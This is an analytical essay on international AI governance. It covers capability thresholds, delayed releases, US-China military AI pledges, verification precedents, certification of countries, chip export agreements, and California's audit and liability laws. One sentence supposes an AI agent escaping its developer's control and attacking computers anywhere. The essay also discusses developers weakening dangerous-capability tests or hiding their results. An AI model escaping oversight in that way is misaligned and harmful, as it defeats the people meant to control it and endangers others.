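Capability thresholds are agreements to stop, or add safeguards, once a model can do something dangerous. The developer usually runs the test, and the result depends on how hard it tries to get the model to succeed. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task at each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the model would fall below it if given one attempt and above it if given ten. A rule can fix the number of attempts, but it can't easily make engineers look for better methods. Outsiders may never know whether a weak test was dishonest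 or just badly designed.

An agreement to delay release is easier to enforce, because everyone can see when a product goes on sale. If a rival has a finished model and can release it a week later, a developer that breaks the agreement gains only a week's lead. The agreement is weaker when one developer is months ahead. It also doesn't cover use inside the company, where a developer could use an unreleased model to help develop the next one. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, proposed that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Those duties would have to cover internal use, or the agreement would mainly delay sales.

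Developers have even less incentive to report dangerous test results honestly. Victims of radio interference experience it whether or not the other side admits causing it, but a dangerous test result may exist only in the developer's files. Publishing the result can bring regulation and delay, which the developer can avoid by hiding it, as long as no employee talks. A strict reporting duty could even discourage testing, since developers would have no results to report if they didn't test.

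The promise on military AI that followed the Shenzhen meeting has a similar problem. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. For nuclear weapons, each state has good reason to keep such a promise even if the other breaks it, because an AI that launched a missile by mistake could get its own country destroyed. For drones or air defence, though, an army may gain valuable seconds by leaving humans out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

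### Do the easy tasks matter least?

If companies already follow a common protocol because it benefits them, a treaty requiring them to follow it adds little. Downs and his colleagues warned more generally that high compliance with a treaty may only mean that its rules require little. The Model Context Protocol spread among competing American and Chinese companies without any diplomacy, and it has not led any of them to train models more slowly.

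Easy agreements might even make harder ones less likely, because leaders can present an easy one as a success and feel less pressure to attempt more. Bessent counted the promise on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip, though it has no public means of verification. When the two presidents agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

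Talks on easy tasks can create a lasting habit of meeting, but they can still stop in a crisis, when governments most need them. The usual argument for easy tasks is that they build channels and habits that governments need for harder ones. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The US and Chinese armed forces already have talks on safety at sea, which began under a 1998 agreement. China cancelled these talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. The two sides met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and settled the topics for 2027, according to World Journal (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States.

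Nuclear testing is better evidence for the reply. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests, but did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because Washington doubted that it could verify Soviet compliance. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Two years later the governments agreed on detailed verification rules, and the treaty took effect. The experiment was limited enough for both sides to accept, and it addressed the doubts about verification that had held up the treaty. Relations had also improved greatly under Gorbachev, so the experiment does not fully explain the agreement. States also cooperated routinely for years under the Open Skies Treaty, which let them fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but the United States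 left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

These cases suggest that when states cooperate on easy tasks, the subject matters more than the habit of meeting. Governments would learn nothing about checking a limit on training from another protocol for shopping agents, but they might from joint work on how to inspect a data centre without exposing its owner's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues find that verification research is one of the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. Neither side would have to accept a limit before starting the research, and either could use the results to decide whether a limit was worth signing.

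## Could AI developers be given a benefit that works like recorded priority?

A satellite operator with an entry in the Master Register gets protection it cannot provide for itself, because other governments must take its frequencies into account. An AI developer that registered a training run would get no such protection and would not need it, because one company's training does not interfere with another's.

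Some governments have made developers report large training runs anyway. They usually measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the main thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a 2023 US executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10²⁶. Reporting gives the government information and brings the developer more scrutiny, so a developer has reason to stay just below the threshold.

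Any right attached to a training run would also be short-lived, because a run lasts months, whereas a satellite may use its frequencies for 15 years. Proposals for international agreements also differ 10,000-fold in where they set the lowest threshold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some researchers want to revise it as often as every couple of months, because better algorithms need less computing for the same result.

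A government could make registration valuable by giving the first developer to register an exclusive right, such as two years as the only seller of models at a certain level. But this would make racing more attractive. In the earlier example of two developers competing for a prize worth 100, a developer gained by rushing alone if it put its loss from a catastrophe below 600. If the exclusive right raised the value of winning to 140, that threshold would rise to 840.

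Developers might also register training runs they don't intend to carry out, as governments have done with satellites. A deadline for starting the run would discourage this, but it would also push developers to train sooner. A safer reward would be the same for everyone who complied, whatever the date, which would mean giving up priority by date.

Chips and electricity are scarcer than entries in a register. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call computing power "rivalrous", meaning that if one owner has it, another cannot. But registering a training run does not secure either input. Chipmakers sell to customers that pay enough and order early, and power companies decide which data centres to connect. Some connect them in order of application, which gives an early applicant something like date priority. But the power company needs to know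 how much electricity the data centre will use, not whether its owner will train a model or answer customers' questions. Supply can also grow as factories make more chips, whereas nobody can duplicate an orbital position.

A government could change this by letting only registered developers buy chips in bulk. The reward would then come from the government's control over chips, and the register would only list who qualified.

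### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose access to markets as the reward. Governments that already regulate AI would help other countries set up regulators and agree with them on minimum safety standards. The governments would then create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies, checking that each country had put the standards into law and that its regulator could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the developers, which should reduce the risk that foreign inspectors steal the developers' secrets.

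Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to those states. After a transition period, a state might have to write these trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

The last requirement addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that imposing them is a burden each state would rather leave to others. Under this requirement, a state that failed to enforce the bans would lose its own access, so, as Trager and colleagues point out, states would have to act together to *avoid* enforcing the rules.

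The scheme can work this way only if it covers a large part of the world market. Suppose a country could sell AI products worth 30 billion euros a year abroad if every market were open to it, and meeting the standards would cost it 10 billion. If certified states made up a fifth of the market, it would lose 6 billion by staying out, so it would not join. It would join once they made up more than a third, and adding its market would make membership more valuable to the next country. But if the standards required it to give up a model worth 100 billion a year, it would stay out even if every other country had joined.

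Civil aviation works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country doesn't meet the organisation's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But governments may include trade measures mainly in treaties they already expect to keep.

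Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. An inspector can stop an airliner when it lands, but software crosses borders over the internet, and a customs officer cannot tell whether a model from an uncertified country helped to design a car's brakes. The organisation might also certify a country whose regulator had missed a secret training run. Even an honest regulator has limited tools. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

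Trager and colleagues expect leading AI states to join because they want both safe AI and foreign customers. Their companies may also support strict rules, because one major accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as reactor accidents did with nuclear power. This shared risk is the proposal's closest parallel to mutual interference. But a developer that considers itself careful may expect the accident to happen at another company, and would then want stricter rules mainly for its competitors.

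The European Commission already has a simpler power over its own market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission acts against a particular developer rather than a whole country, and it doesn't need other governments to agree.

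A developer can still leave the European market. If it earns 8 billion euros a year there, it would accept European conditions that cost it 3 billion, but it would leave rather than give up a model that earned it 20 billion elsewhere. The Commission also cannot restrict sales in those other markets.

Both schemes also leave out military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the AI Act excludes systems marketed solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI. A government could therefore avoid either scheme by putting a project under its military.

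### Chips as a reward

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether states met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the standards.

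They would start by giving each chip an identity number and recording its owners in a registry. Belfield thinks this could begin with reports from just six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Each seller would then be responsible for knowing where its chips went, and auditors would make random checks. Later chips would have built-in security features. For example, a computer could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. A chip 8,000 kilometres farther away than it should be would reply at least 53 milliseconds late, because light takes that long to travel the extra distance and back. Belfield's estimate of a few microseconds for a chip diverted from Europe to China is therefore much too low.

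Chips make a good reward because buyers keep needing new ones. Old chips soon become uncompetitive, so a state cannot stay at the frontier for long by stockpiling them. The supply chain is also very concentrated. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. If several states each control a step that nobody else can perform, any one of them can stop the supply, even if the others want to sell. With radio interference, by contrast, a single unwilling neighbour can spoil a frequency for everyone.

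But denying a state new chips may only delay a dangerous model. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed to train a given model every year, and a state that has been cut off owns an eighth of the chips needed today. Three years from now, the state could train that model with the chips it already has. The leaders would have better models by then, but this one would be no safer.

Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling, better algorithms and domestic chip production. He wrote in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small in scale and that self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away for states under export controls. The reward will lose value as states get closer to self-sufficiency, and a state that fears being cut off has more reason to get there sooner. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might also resent a system that lets others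 decide whether they may buy chips.

The two leading AI states fit the scheme badly. The United States helps control the supply, so it does not need to earn access. Its allies could in theory withhold their part of the supply, but those in East Asia rely on the United States for their defence. Belfield makes this point when discussing whether the allies could run an AI project without the United States.

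The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Belfield argues that his agreement would at least offer a way to loosen such restrictions. But China would have to open its projects to inspection first and trust the United States to keep selling it chips afterwards. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China.

### Does an audit protect a developer in court?

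Governments could also reward certified developers by protecting them from lawsuits. California considered this in 2025 in a bill, SB 813. The law firm Pillsbury described the bill's "certification shield" as a defence against certain civil claims. According to the official summaries of the bill's successive versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if an approved private organisation had certified the model at the time of an injury, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

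The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such presumption. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

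A developer can therefore use a favourable audit in court as evidence that it was careful, but certification is not a defence by itself. The injured person can presumably use the same audit if it warned of the fault that caused the harm. Failing to meet a standard also does not create liability by itself.

Another Californian law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence on other points, such as whether the harm was foreseeable (DLA Piper, 2025), and a good audit might help them do that.

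Replacing a presumption with mere evidence could greatly reduce the financial benefit to developers. Suppose a developer faces claims of $1 billion and has a 30 per cent chance of losing. If a presumption of care cut that chance to 10 per cent, certification would save the developer $200 million on average. If an audit used as evidence cut it only to 27 per cent, the average saving would be $30 million, which may not be enough to justify giving an auditor access to an unreleased model.

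California probably gave up little safety by dropping the presumption, though. As long as auditors cannot reliably tell whether a model is dangerous, a strong liability shield would give certified developers less reason to look for dangers the auditors missed. The shield would also matter least in the worst catastrophes, where the damage could far exceed everything the developer owned.

California did create a register in September 2026 under a separate law, AB 1405, but according to CIO Dive it is for AI auditors, not models or training runs.

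### A share of the benefits

States that agree not to build dangerous systems could receive a share of what others build. Trager and colleagues want their proposed organisation, or a separate one, to spread safe AI technology to its members. Belfield's proposed agency would help these states with skills and computing power. He compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and monitors peaceful uses of nuclear energy. By his count, 178 of the UN's 193 members had joined the IAEA.

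The provider must be able to withdraw the benefit if the recipient breaks the agreement. A state that has received a model's weights can keep using them after a breach, but the provider can cut off a state the same day if it only uses the model over the internet or rents time on a foreign supercomputer.

The value of this threat depends on how soon the provider discovers a breach. Suppose access is worth 5 billion euros a year to a state, while a prohibited model of its own would be worth 8 billion a year but cost 10 billion and take three years to build. If the provider noticed only when the model was finished and then cut off access, the state would gain 3 billion a year and recover its costs in a little over three years. If the provider noticed at the start and cut off access, the state would also lose 15 billion during construction. It would need more than eight years after construction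 to recover its costs, and the model would be long out of date by then.

A leading AI state would provide these benefits rather than receive them. It might do so if it feared that other states would otherwise build unsafe models, but it would offer less to a rival that could use the same help for its armed forces.

| Benefit | Who controls it | Can they exclude a violator? | Can they detect a breach? | Does a leading AI state need it? |
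|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales abroad | States with large markets | Yes for AI products, less for goods made with AI | They can check the regulator, but may miss a secret run | It helps, but the home market may be enough |
| Advanced chips | The United States and a few allies | Yes, unless it smuggles chips or makes its own | They may notice a large cluster, but not what it is computing | The United States no, China yes for now |
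| Legal protection | Legislatures and courts | Yes | Often only after harm | No, it writes its own laws |
| Shared technology | States and companies that are ahead | Yes for services, no for weights already delivered | Only with monitoring | No, it is the provider |

### A prohibited model for use at home

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and country N has not joined it. A company in N trains a model above that limit and uses it only in N, to run factories and write software for domestic customers.

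The European Commission cannot withdraw a model from the European market if nobody offers it there. Trager and colleagues' trade bans would also affect N's carmakers and other exporters whose goods depended on AI from N. But certified states would already exclude those goods because N had no certificate. Training the prohibited model would not increase the penalty, so the penalty would deter neither the company nor its government. Iran had a similar problem with Starlink because it had never granted Starlink a licence that it could threaten to revoke.

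The trade bans could still persuade N to join the agreement. If the model is worth 20 billion euros, N's government will stay out when joining would gain its exporters 5 billion a year, but it will probably join and shut the project down when they would gain 50 billion. The company would lose money as a result, so N would have to enforce the decision under its own law.

The need for chips may be a bigger obstacle. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 per cent of that. The company would need about 290,000 H100s to finish in 100 days, or about 80,000 to finish in a year, and fewer if it had newer chips. So many chips would be hard to smuggle. If the company rented them from a data centre in a member state, that state could order the owner to stop. But if N makes its own chips or bought enough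 before the agreement, its suppliers have lost most of their power over this run.

Legal protection is irrelevant because the company's customers would sue in N's courts under N's law. Other states could offer N a share of their technology if it stopped the project. This might work, but a generous offer could encourage other governments to start projects in the hope of a similar deal.

A model used only in its home country can still endanger other countries. Trager and colleagues note that thieves can copy a model exactly and move it over the internet, and an agent that escaped the company's control could attack computers anywhere. Other states would have good reason to stop the project, but if N does not need their markets, chips or technology, they can only use persuasion or threaten sabotage.

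### Who would have to enforce each scheme?

Certification could become self-enforcing among countries that are not at the frontier. Once enough of the world market had joined, each member would gain more from access than it lost by following the standards, and would enforce the trade bans to protect its own certificate. But a few large markets would have to start the scheme, and members would have to be willing to exclude any state that broke the rules. Excluding the United States would mean doing without American models, which might hurt members more than it hurt American companies. In that case, the US government would have little reason to take the threat of exclusion seriously.

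Sharing technology could also support a self-enforcing agreement, if the provider renewed access regularly and could detect a breach early. The provider would gain by continuing as long as it worried more about the recipient's own project than about the expense. If the provider handed over all the technology at the start, the recipient would no longer have a reason to comply.

The chip agreement would mostly be ordinary enforcement by the United States and its allies. A country that imports chips might follow the rules to keep its supply, but it could do nothing comparable if the United States broke them. The supplier countries have their own reason to keep the agreement with each other, because none wants an unregulated "compute haven" (Belfield's term) to undercut its companies. Legal protection in California and the Commission's power over the European market are also ordinary enforcement,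 by a court and a regulator.

None of these schemes gives the United States and China something that each can withhold from the other. The two countries do have this in trade, where the United States controls advanced chips and China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need. In 2025 each restricted exports to the other and later eased some of its restrictions in return for similar steps. They could in principle add a limit on AI training to such an exchange, so that either could stop supplies if it found a breach. But both governments already restrict these supplies in disputes over tariffs and security. A country could therefore lose chips or rare earths even while its developers kept to the limit, and the threat of losing them would no longer be a reason to comply.
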